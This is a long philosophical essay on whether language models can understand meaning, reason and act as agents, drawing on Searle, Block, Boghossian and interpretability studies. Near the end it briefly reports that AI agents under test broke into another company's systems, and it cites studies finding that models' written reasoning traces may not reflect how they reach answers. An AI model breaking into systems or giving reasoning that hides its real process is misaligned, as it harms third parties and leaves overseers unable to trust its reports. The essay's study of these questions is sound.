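Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could check whether such a state can be wrong. Suppose a model is given a sentence with a singular subject but predicts a plural verb. The researchers use a probe to see whether the model's internal activity represents the subject as plural. If it does, they change only that part of the activity so that it represents the subject as singular, then let the model continue. If the model now predicts a singular verb, the original mistake probably came from a false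 representation. But this would be a representation of grammar, and it is harder to determine whether a model can represent anything outside the text.

### Training that rewards accuracy

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2025) that a language model's internal states can represent the world. What people write depends on what the world is like, so the training text links the model to the world indirectly. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't seem to select for keeping track of the world, since the model can score well by predicting people's mistakes. But if a state's function is what it was selected for, later training can give internal states the function of representing the facts, provided those states survive because they help produce accurate answers.

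Raters can reward only what looks accurate to them, so this training may partly select for answers that sound right. There are also two published objections to the argument.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that models that aren't trained on people's ratings also produce apparently meaningful text. If the ratings made the text meaningful, the same sentence could be meaningful from a model trained on ratings but not from one trained without them.

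In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) imagines a model so good that later training changes none of its weights. A copy made before that training would be identical to the trained model, yet Mollo and Millière's theory implies that only the trained model could refer to things in the world, which Søgaard finds absurd.

A selection theorist needn't agree, because a perfect counterfeit bill also differs from a real one only in its history. But both copies would give the same answers, so on this theory, whether a model's states were about the world would make no difference to anything it did. Anyone who wants meaning to explain a model's behaviour has a reason to prefer a theory based on causal links and use.

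Søgaard thinks that the structure of a model's internal states can also help determine what they are about. One piece of evidence comes from translation. A language model represents each word as a point in a space, and the points for different languages form similar patterns. Researchers have lined up these patterns to produce bilingual dictionaries without giving the computer any translations. So the relations between words contain more information than Harnad's dictionary example might suggest. But such a dictionary connects one set of representations to another, so it would teach you Chinese only if you already understood the other language. Søgaard calls this connection "weak" reference, to distinguish it from reference to the things themselves.

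### Libraries and newly coined names

A machine can print meaningful words without understanding them. Lederman and Mahowald explore the view, based on an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are like libraries or printing presses. On this view, a model has no beliefs or intentions, and its words mean something only because the people who wrote its training text meant something by them. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make them.

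Unlike photocopiers, language models produce new sentences, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these can inherit their meaning from human writing. They begin with two simpler programs. The first picks words at random from its data. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together by chance. The second takes real sentences and swaps the names, so it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. A language model preserves more than grammar. It produces intelligible text if it is trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if it is trained on gibberish.

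A defender of the Syntax premise can accept all this, because it gives the model no more understanding than a photocopier has. Newly coined names are a bigger problem for that view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him. In another example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names the parts, which didn't exist until it drew them, and then uses those names to describe the picture.

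If the names refer, perhaps some person's intentions explain how. Lederman and Mahowald consider several possibilities and find problems with all of them:

- The people who rated the model's answers: a model without such training could probably coin names too.
- The model's makers: two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if the names referred only when one of the teams had built it.
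- The user: a random process could produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader: a frog might evolve to croak something that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald think that the reader's intentions are the most promising of these, but that this approach needs more work. The problem would disappear if the model itself had intentions. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. The explanation has to make accurate predictions in many different circumstances and be easy to use. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, there is already evidence that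 language models have such states. They don't claim that interpretationism is true, and they say that it doesn't require the models to be conscious or intelligent.

Searle rejects this approach. In *Can Computers Think?* he recalls asking John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle thinks any theory that implies thermostats have beliefs must be false. Interpretationists can reply that a thermostat is so simple that talk of beliefs hardly helps to predict it. This doesn't fully answer Searle, because he thinks that whether something has a mind can't depend on what is useful for predicting it.

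### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than the library view and deny that a model's words mean anything. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models lack these intentions.

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it's the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement is false, even though the others would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention helps determine what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions matter even for unambiguous words, because any sound or mark could belong to many possible languages.

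They have simple intentions in mind. Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the sports equipment, and her intention is just one of these concepts causing what she says. They think language models can't have even this. A model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. It is trained only on which tokens follow which, and it has no way to determine whether its numbers encode English, proteins or the brain activity of a fish.

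The first of these points is true only when the text enters the network. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then adjusts the numbers for a word according to the words around it. So a model can process "bat" differently in a text about caves than in one about cricket. Anthropic's rhyming experiment found an internal state for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the line and helped cause the line to end with that word. If that state is about rabbits, it looks a lot like an intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's undemanding sense.

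Some critics would deny that a model's concept of a rabbit is about rabbits, since people could interpret the model's numbers in many different ways. But the same is true of patterns of firing in a person's brain. The pulses that reach a neuron don't indicate whether they come from the eyes or the ears. If a person's concept of a rabbit is still about rabbits, something must make it so, and we need to know what that is before we can say that a model lacks it.

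Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use an AND gate to criticise the theory that words get their meanings from their roles in reasoning. On that theory, a system means "and" if it infers the combination of two statements from the statements, and each statement from the combination. But an AND gate has the same structure, and its 1s and 0s could stand for bright and dim lights. So the structure yields the meaning of "and" only if the things it combines are already statements. This is a good objection to the idea that structure alone fixes meaning, but it doesn't apply to theories that add causal links or a history of selection.

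They also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. They think a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same text, so its output can't depend on what the words mean. But if English* only swapped the meanings of "hot" and "cold", people would write that ice is hot, and the model would learn different patterns. To leave the text unchanged, English* would have to change the meanings of a great many words together, so that people still had reason to write the same sentences. The example therefore shows at most that text doesn't completely fix its own meaning, just as a table of distances between towns doesn't show whether a map drawn from it is the right way round or a mirror image.

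To explain why chatbots are useful anyway, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare their output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. We can read the trail as if a person had written it. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and say that we can learn a lot by treating a chatbot's output this way. But unlike the ant's trail, a chatbot's answers depend on the question in a systematic way, so the comparison leaves out the main reason people think its words mean something.

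### Excluding machines without excluding brains

Suppose Searle is thinking about Kansas City, and we describe his brain as a computer program. We could write a 1 for every neuron that is firing and a 0 for every neuron that isn't, and add rules for getting from each row of digits to the next. If neurons needed more detail, we could use more digits. A person could follow these rules without ever learning that Searle was thinking about Kansas City. We wouldn't conclude that his thought was about nothing, because the description leaves out whatever makes it about Kansas City.

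(3) may well be true, since we can't learn what a system's states are about from a purely formal description of it. But this applies to formal descriptions of brains as well as computers. To show that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it, a defender of the Syntax premise needs a theory of meaning that identifies something brains have besides their form, and must then show that computers lack it.

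If meaning depends on causal links, use or selection, that doesn't exclude computers in general, although it may exclude particular ones. Intentions can't be used to exclude computers until someone explains what gives an intention its own content. Consciousness is another possible requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Anyone defending the conclusion this way has to show both that understanding requires consciousness and that computers don't have it. The remaining possibility is that meaning depends on some biological power of the brain, but nobody can check whether chips have that power until someone says what it is.

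## What reasoning requires, and whether a machine can meet it

Arguments about whether computers understand anything often end in a stalemate, because people can't agree on what understanding is. Reasoning is a little easier to define. The trouble is that philosophers have defined it in several ways, and a system may reason on one definition but not on another. We can try the definitions out on a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

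- All whales are mammals.
- All mammals breathe air.
- So all whales breathe air.

A machine can print the conclusion of an argument after its two premises. The definitions of reasoning differ on what else must happen for the machine to have inferred that conclusion.

### From similar cases to general rules

The least demanding definition comes from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who wanted it to include clever animals that lack language. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a reasoner can have internal states that are more like maps than sentences, sort new cases by their similarity to old ones, and follow rules of thumb that suit its surroundings instead of rules of logic.

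A system like this needs no equivalent of the word "all". It might place whales near seals and dolphins on its map of animals, associate that region with coming up to breathe, and predict that a whale it has never seen will do the same. This is more than a memorised link between "whale" and "air", because the system could make the same prediction about a porpoise. But similarity can mislead. A whale looks a lot like a big fish, so a system that compared animals by shape would predict that it has gills.

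Another philosopher, Nicholas Shea, distinguishes steps that work only for particular contents from steps that work the same way whatever the content is. A network that outputs "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned something about those words that it can't apply to others. The rule of modus ponens, which goes from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", works equally well whatever P and Q are about. We could test whether a system handles the syllogism in this general way by using invented words. From "all blickets are wugs" and "all wugs are daxes", it should conclude that all blickets are daxes.

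A rule of logic is reliable because it depends only on the form of the symbols, and Searle's complaint about computers is that they handle symbols only by their form. A person who could follow the argument about whales but not the one about blickets would be a poor reasoner. Searle could still say that the symbols have to mean something before anyone can use them to reason about whales. But then the computer lacks meaning, and its formal steps are not at fault.

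Ordinary programs meet Shea's condition easily. A few lines of code can apply the rule about blickets to any three words. A program that alphabetizes names also meets the condition, because it works the same way for every list. This suggests that the condition alone isn't enough for reasoning.

### Logical steps and mental habits

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a stricter definition. They say that a step from one mental state to another is a "bare inferential transition" if it meets three conditions:

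- Both states have parts that fit together like the words in a sentence.
- A logical rule built into the system leads from the first state to the second because of how those parts are arranged.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

A mind with the right rule will go from the thought that Bertha is a brown cow to the thought that Bertha is a cow. In the syllogism, the rule leads from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "all A are C", and the whale premises fit it because "mammals" comes at the end of one and the beginning of the other. Buckner's maps don't have the structure these rules need, because they are like pictures. However you cut up a picture of a whale, each piece shows part of the whale, whereas a sentence can be correctly divided only in certain ways.

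Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association. If you ate a banana every morning and thought about breakfast every evening, the thought of a banana tomorrow might start to trigger the thought of something yellow tomorrow, without any logic. The two processes can look alike, but they change in different ways. If you found out that bananas were really red and someone had been tricking you, you would stop inferring that a banana was yellow. But seeing that there was no good reason for a mere association wouldn't make it go away. For that, you would have to come across one thing without the other, again and again.

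Inference in this sense doesn't have to be conscious. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), people saw a statement of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds, followed by "P" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made "Q" easier for them to process. Briefly seeing "Q" instead didn't make "P" easier to process. The logical rule only allows inferring "Q" from "P", whereas an association between the two would probably have worked in both directions.

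### Taking the premises as support

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, requires more than this. In his example, a man wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, then the streets are wet. He concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference is quick and almost effortless, but he makes it consciously and voluntarily.

Boghossian's Taking Condition requires that the thinker take his premises to support his conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. For example, to infer that whales breathe air from the premises that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air, you have to treat those premises as your reasons for the conclusion. Coming to believe it after thinking about mammals isn't enough.

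Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a built-in rule already provides an implicit kind of taking. They also describe an explicit kind, which is being ready to think "P, therefore Q". A logician whose theory says that modus ponens is invalid may still have a mind built to follow it, so she will keep drawing conclusions by a rule she officially rejects. Someone who accepts the rule draws the same conclusions and also endorses the step.

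Other philosophers reject the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, and that we don't need it to understand what inference is. Millière and Buckner report a common objection that accounts of this kind make reasoning too intellectual, because they exclude unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. Another question is how taking the premises to support the conclusion could lead anyone to draw it.

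### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, who wrote the *Alice* books, raised this problem in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises and refuses to accept the conclusion until Achilles can force him to by logic. Carroll's argument is about the sides of a triangle, but whales will do:

- (A) All whales are mammals.
- (B) All mammals breathe air.
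- (Z) All whales breathe air.

The Tortoise accepts (A) and (B) but not (Z). Achilles asks him to accept one more statement, (C): if (A) and (B) are true, (Z) must be true. The Tortoise accepts (C) once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he still doesn't accept (Z). Achilles says that if (A), (B) and (C) are true, (Z) must be true, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as (D). When the narrator comes back months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise thinks there are several million steps to go.

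Achilles's mistake is to treat the rule of inference as one more premise. However many premises he writes down, the Tortoise still has to infer (Z) from them. A reasoner must at some point move from premises to conclusion without relying on a further stated rule.

The Taking Condition faces the same problem. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is another belief, like (C), then the thinker needs a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion. Boghossian doesn't think appealing to unconscious processes would help, because he is interested in reasoning that a person does and can be aware of the grounds for. Wright (2012) agrees that it wouldn't help if we keep the Taking Condition, so he concludes that we should drop it. Boghossian keeps it and, according to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, holds that following a rule is a basic relation that nobody can analyse further,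 and that reasoning may therefore be as hard to explain scientifically as consciousness. Their own solution is that a mind's basic rules are part of how it is built, so it doesn't have to represent them.

The problem of the notebook applies to computers too. A Python program is a list of statements, and the interpreter that carries them out is itself a list of instructions for the processor. If every list needed another list to explain how to follow it, no program would ever run. The lists end at the circuits. When an AND gate receives two high voltages, its output goes high without any further instructions.

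Some steps in a person's reasoning must happen without her first inferring that they are justified. If every step had to wait for such an inference, she would never finish, like Achilles in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles." People often complain that a machine's steps are merely mechanical, in that one state leads to the next without the machine understanding why it should. But since human reasoning also depends on steps taken without such an inference, the fact that a gate doesn't understand why its output should be high is no reason to deny that the whole machine reasons.

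This doesn't show that mechanical steps are enough for reasoning, since a stone also falls without consulting a rule. Someone who agrees with Boghossian can say that a person's most basic steps are still things she does, whereas a logic gate's output just happens. That may be true, but if rule-following can't be analysed, they can't say what the person has that the machine lacks, and we have no way to check whether a machine has it.

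### A machine with every reply

Ned Block's machine that looks up its replies, now called Blockhead, is a much better case for critics. In Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a huge team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them all on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you answer, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth.

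If you asked this machine what follows from the two premises about whales, it would answer correctly, as it would about blickets or anything else you had time to type. Block says it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because somebody on the team thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the man's brilliant moves aren't evidence that he is brilliant.

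Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't think the process has to be like ours. Martians who think quite differently from us could still be intelligent, and so could a machine if its makers gave it general ways to learn and solve problems. He adds that the machine's intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though we owe a lot of it to our parents.

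*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept, because the programmers can choose whatever replies an intelligent person would give. The machine couldn't discuss this morning's news, but Block points out that neither could an intelligent person stuck on a desert island.

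Nobody could build Blockhead. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates the size of a table that stores a reply to every 100-word conversation in a language of 10,000 words. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, such conversations. At about 1,300 bits per reply, the table would need roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Choi also draws a general distinction between memorising and what he calls knowing. A system memorises a subject if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and knows the subject if a description of fixed length yields an unlimited number of answers. With a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns, a table of syllogisms like the one about whales would need 1,000 × 999 × 998 entries, or nearly a billion. The rule "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" takes one line and covers any number of nouns.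 The basic contrast is useful, though the definition has some odd results. For example, a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers doesn't know addition in Choi's sense, because longer numbers would need more gates.

Facts about a machine's workings can therefore count against the claim that it reasons. An engineer who traced what Blockhead reads from its memory would find it comparing your sentences with a list and copying out the next line. Block describes a real program that is nearly as bad, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would find the word "father" and ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but anyone who read its 200 or so lines of code could see that it drew no conclusions about fathers.

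As with the two noughts and crosses programs, the evidence is about which process the machine runs, not its gates. Looking things up doesn't by itself rule out reasoning, since a four-row table can describe any two-input gate. The important difference is between a machine that stores whole answers and one that combines small steps to reach answers nobody stored.

The philosopher Yuk Hui raises a similar doubt when he questions whether more data will automatically produce machines that know more, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026). He cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who can't forget anything and therefore can't generalise. Researchers can investigate whether language models have the same limitation.

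### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to read short programs and give the value of one variable. A simplified program might look like this:

```
k = 7
r = 2
m = k
s = r
p = m
```

To find *p*, you have to trace it to *m*, then to *k*, then to 7. The lines about *r* and *s* are there to distract you. The chains in the experiment were up to four steps long. Programming languages normally handle this by storing each variable's value at an address in memory, but nobody had built such a mechanism into the network.

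The network went through three phases as it trained. At first it guessed numbers at random. Then it learned a shortcut, which was to favour assignments near the start of the program. In the example, using the first line would give 7, which is right for *p* but wrong for *s*. Eventually it learned to follow the chain systematically.

The researchers changed the network's internal states to see what this method depended on. According to Millière and Buckner, the network used its internal numbers as a kind of memory with addresses. Components called attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, moved values along the chain in the same way whatever the variables and values were. This is very different from a table of answers, and Millière and Buckner call it a clear case of the kind of content-independent process that Shea describes. (Millière worked on both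 papers.)

Following the chain is much like reasoning that whales breathe air because they are mammals and mammals breathe air. But this network learned only one artificial task, and the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text does the same when it answers a question about whales.

### When knowledge gets in the way

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) looked for such a process in language models, using syllogisms with symbols in place of ordinary words. For example, the correct way to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore all A are" is C, but a model could wrongly repeat B because it has already appeared twice. The researchers found a circuit, a small part of the network, that suppresses the repeated middle term, here B, while other components carry the relevant information forward. They report that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for these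 syllogisms, and that similar mechanisms appeared in models of different designs and sizes.

A model could suppress the middle term without understanding why the conclusion follows. "All A are C" doesn't follow from "all A are B" and "all C are B". All whales are mammals and all dogs are mammals, but no whale is a dog. A circuit that only suppressed B would still complete the sentence with C. So researchers need to test a model on invalid arguments as well as valid ones to find out whether it follows the rule.

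The circuit also became less reliable when ordinary words replaced the symbols. For example, the argument "all whales are mammals, all mammals live on land, so all whales live on land" is valid, but its conclusion is false because the second premise is false. In cases like this, what a model has learned about the world can override the circuit and keep the model from giving the logical answer.

People have the same weakness. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and they find some problems much easier in familiar settings. In one well-known puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to say which cards to turn over to check whether every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is the A and the 7, but most people leave out the 7. If the cards show drinks and ages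 instead, and the rule is a minimum drinking age, most people see they have to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models show similar effects on such tasks.

As with the altered surgeon riddle, such mistakes don't prove that a model can't reason. What they show depends on their cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a system can have a built-in rule and still break it often, as long as it does so because another system interferes or because of a lower-level fault, such as a blow to the head. If the model's knowledge of whales is a separate system that interferes, the model may have the rule and sometimes fail to apply it. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say that a belief can't block a built-in rule, so if that knowledge is a belief, the failures suggest that the rule isn't built in.

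The same difficulty arises for people who reject a valid argument because they don't believe the conclusion. It may be less serious for them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people's beliefs hardly affected their judgments of whether a conclusion followed.

### Written steps that may not matter

Many recent models write out steps before they answer. These "reasoning traces" look like the best evidence that the models reason, since you can read an argument from beginning to end. A person working through a proof on paper relies on each line to get the next one. If a model relied on its written steps in the same way, its trace would show how it reached its answer.

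Millière and Buckner report that a model doesn't always use the reasoning it prints. In some 2025 studies, whether a reasoning trace was logically valid had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. Some models did better after training on traces that were invalid or nonsensical. So a model can print a flawless argument about whales without having used it, just as another model explained a sum by the method taught in school when it had worked out the answer differently.

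It isn't obvious why nonsense should help. One possibility is that writing more tokens gives the model more rounds of computation, and that it uses those rounds to do something useful that the words don't describe. Mathematical results show that extra steps let a transformer solve problems it can't solve in a single pass. If this is the explanation, the model may be reasoning, but not in the text we read.

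The studies don't show that traces never affect the answer. To test one, you could change "whales are mammals" to "whales are fish" halfway through and see whether the rest of the answer changed to match. If it didn't, the model would not be using the written argument to reach its conclusion.

### Proofs that others can check

A mathematical proof is better evidence in one way, because other people can check it without knowing how its author found it. "Resolution of Erdős Problem #728" (2026) describes a proof found by two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, for a problem Paul Erdős had posed about products of whole numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a separate program check every step, although people still had to judge whether the statement it proved was the one Erdős had in mind.

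Experts have to check other results by reading them. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research. OpenAI first thought its answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. A proof can look convincing and still be wrong, so newer claims of this kind are weaker evidence until a proof checker or independent experts confirm them.

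A correct proof of something new can't have come from a table of stored proofs. Unlike Blockhead, the system must have combined steps in a way that nobody had written down for that problem. It may have tried many combinations and kept the one the checker accepted. But mathematicians also try ideas that don't work, and the checker's steps are as formal and general as any philosophical account of reasoning requires. It is harder to say how much of the reasoning belongs to the language model and how much to the checker.

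### How current systems compare

Current systems seem to meet Buckner's definition on at least some tasks. They solve problems that weren't in their training data, and researchers have found general procedures inside some networks instead of stored question-answer pairs. Millière and Buckner say more cautiously that the evidence increasingly suggests that models can meet such standards "in principle, if not in practice". A model that solves a hard problem and then fails on a slightly altered riddle may have used a general procedure for the problem and a memorised pattern for the riddle.

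The small network that followed chains of assignments clearly meets Shea's condition. Large language models probably meet it sometimes, as the syllogism circuit suggests, but nobody knows how often they reach answers this way rather than by association. The same model may do both in one answer, as people do.

Researchers haven't settled whether a language model meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition. To show that it does, they would have to show that its internal lists of numbers have parts that work like words in a sentence, and that it follows its rules when nothing interferes. An old-fashioned logic program meets the formal conditions because it stores statements as strings of symbols and has its rules built in. But the definition is about thoughts, which have meanings, so a critic can object that the program's symbols aren't thoughts.

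Nobody has shown that any current system meets Boghossian's condition. His kind of inference starts from beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest that an internal state should count as something like a belief only if it meets four tests:

- It is usually true.
- It is consistent with the model's other states of the same kind.
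- Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- The model uses it to produce its answers.

Existing methods for detecting beliefs don't yet meet this standard. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to pick out true statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to recognise something that often goes with truth, such as sounding like a simple sentence from Wikipedia. Because the failure lies in the probes, it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. Even if models do have beliefs, researchers would still have to find out whether a model takes one as support for another, and the fact that it writes "therefore" between them isn't enough to show this.

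### Whether reason can judge ends

People who say that machines can't reason may mean that a machine never asks whether what it is doing is worth doing. Suppose we add to the argument about whales the premise that an air-breathing animal drowns if a net holds it under water for long enough. It follows that a net can drown a whale this way. A conservationist could use this conclusion to save whales, and a whaler could use it to kill them.

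The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that reason goes no further than this, so both people can use it to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. He wrote in 1739 that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions". Immanuel Kant disagreed and thought that we can also use reason to judge a goal, by asking whether we can justify it, whether we could will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools.

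Kant gives the example of someone who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. The borrower therefore can't consistently want everyone to act as he does. Kant thought this made the plan wrong whatever the borrower wanted.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd applied this dispute to AI in a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon. Science and Culture, which is sympathetic to her view, reports that she heard a computer scientist define intelligence as getting better at optimisation through experience. She thinks this definition brings back Hume's idea of reason and leaves out Kant's. For her, a rational being can imagine a future, set it as a goal and act to bring it about. She points to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI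 company, Hugging Face. The incident is a good example of skill in finding means, but it can't show that no machine could judge ends.

Her argument also depends on Kant being right that people can judge ends by reason alone. If Hume was right, they can't, and a machine that is good at finding means to given ends fully has reason. By that standard, current systems already reason when they work out how to do a task, though not always reliably. A critic who holds them to Kant's standard first has to defend it against Hume's followers.

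Current systems do some of what Kant describes, at least in words. A chatbot can explain what is wrong with the false promise, apply the same test to a plan nobody has described before, and refuse to help. Researchers don't know whether a general principle produces these judgments or whether the model has learned which plans people condemn. They could investigate this the same way as the syllogisms, by changing the details of a plan and looking at what happens inside the model.

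For Kant, judging well isn't enough, because a rational being must also give itself the laws it follows. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui thinks a machine by definition can't do this, since it always follows rules someone else has imposed on it. If this is true by definition, no experiment could count for or against it. But people also learn their principles from parents and teachers, and Kant didn't think this prevented them from being autonomous. He cared about whether they could hold a principle because they saw the reason for it. So we can't conclude that a machine lacks this ability just because its principles came from training.

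## What agency requires, and whether a machine can meet it

Before we ask whose principles a machine follows, we need to know whether it acts at all. The dispute about machines concerns agency in a narrow sense, the capacity to act for a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions a very broad sense in which anything that brings about a change is an agent. Every computer is an agent in that broad sense, and so is frost that bursts a pipe, though frost has no goal.

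Movement alone doesn't show whether something is acting. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compare someone who falls off a cliff with someone who dives into the sea. Apart from a split second at the start, the physics is much the same, but only the diver is acting.

The industry's use of the word "agent" doesn't settle whether a machine can have agency either. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings already distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one in 1995. The weak notion requires a program to work on its own, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative. The strong notion adds human-like properties such as belief and intention.

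We can try out the main accounts of agency on three machines:

- the heating controller, a thermostat with a stored target temperature;
- a chess program that searches ahead and plays the move with the highest score;
- a coding agent of the kind common in 2026, a language model in a loop, which someone has asked to repair a hotel's booking site that shows every date a day late.

### Acting for a reason

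New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* reports that Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A woman asked why she turned on the light can say that she wanted to find her keys, but if you ask why her knee jerked, she can only tell you the cause. If turning on the light also alerts a burglar, that is still something she did, even though she didn't intend it, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

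Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. When a woman presses a light switch to find her keys, she does so because she wants to find them and believes the light will help. The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by accident. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't act. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to rule out such cases.

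The controller's target helps cause the heater to come on, but that isn't enough to make it a desire in this sense. The woman's belief about the light could combine with other desires. If she wanted to stay hidden, the same belief would give her a reason to leave the switch alone. The controller uses a reading of 18 degrees only to compare it with the target.

The chess program comes closer. Its choice resembles a short piece of practical reasoning, in which it aims to win, finds a move that leads to a win, and makes it. Whether the program has a real desire and belief depends on what desires and beliefs are. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have them, which would exclude both the program and dogs. A language model at least seems to have language, though he didn't say that using language was enough.

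*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger case for coding agents and similar systems. Some of them keep text files of what they have observed and what they want, and read these files before choosing what to do. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires were sentences in an internal language of thought. The paper argues that, on his theory, these systems have beliefs and desires, and their language of thought is English. It concludes that many other theories also allow them to have beliefs and desires, but grants that people who define mental states by the detailed workings of human psychology may disagree.

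A sentence in a file could also have no effect on what the coding agent does, like a comment in code. To test this, we could change the agent's note from "the hotel is in Lisbon" to "the hotel is in Tokyo" and see whether the agent sets a different time zone. If it did, and also used the note sensibly in other tasks, the note would function much like a belief.

### Something at stake

A bacterium probably has no beliefs, but many biologists would still say that it acts when it swims towards food. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition that covers such cases. They give three conditions:

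- Individuality: the system itself maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of changes in how it and its surroundings affect each other.
- Normativity: it makes those changes according to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail.

Their examples show why they want all three:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
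|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects. The table is about the tremor.)

The bacterium's norm comes from its organisation. Its chemical processes keep one another going, and any one of them would run down in isolation. Some surroundings are therefore good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

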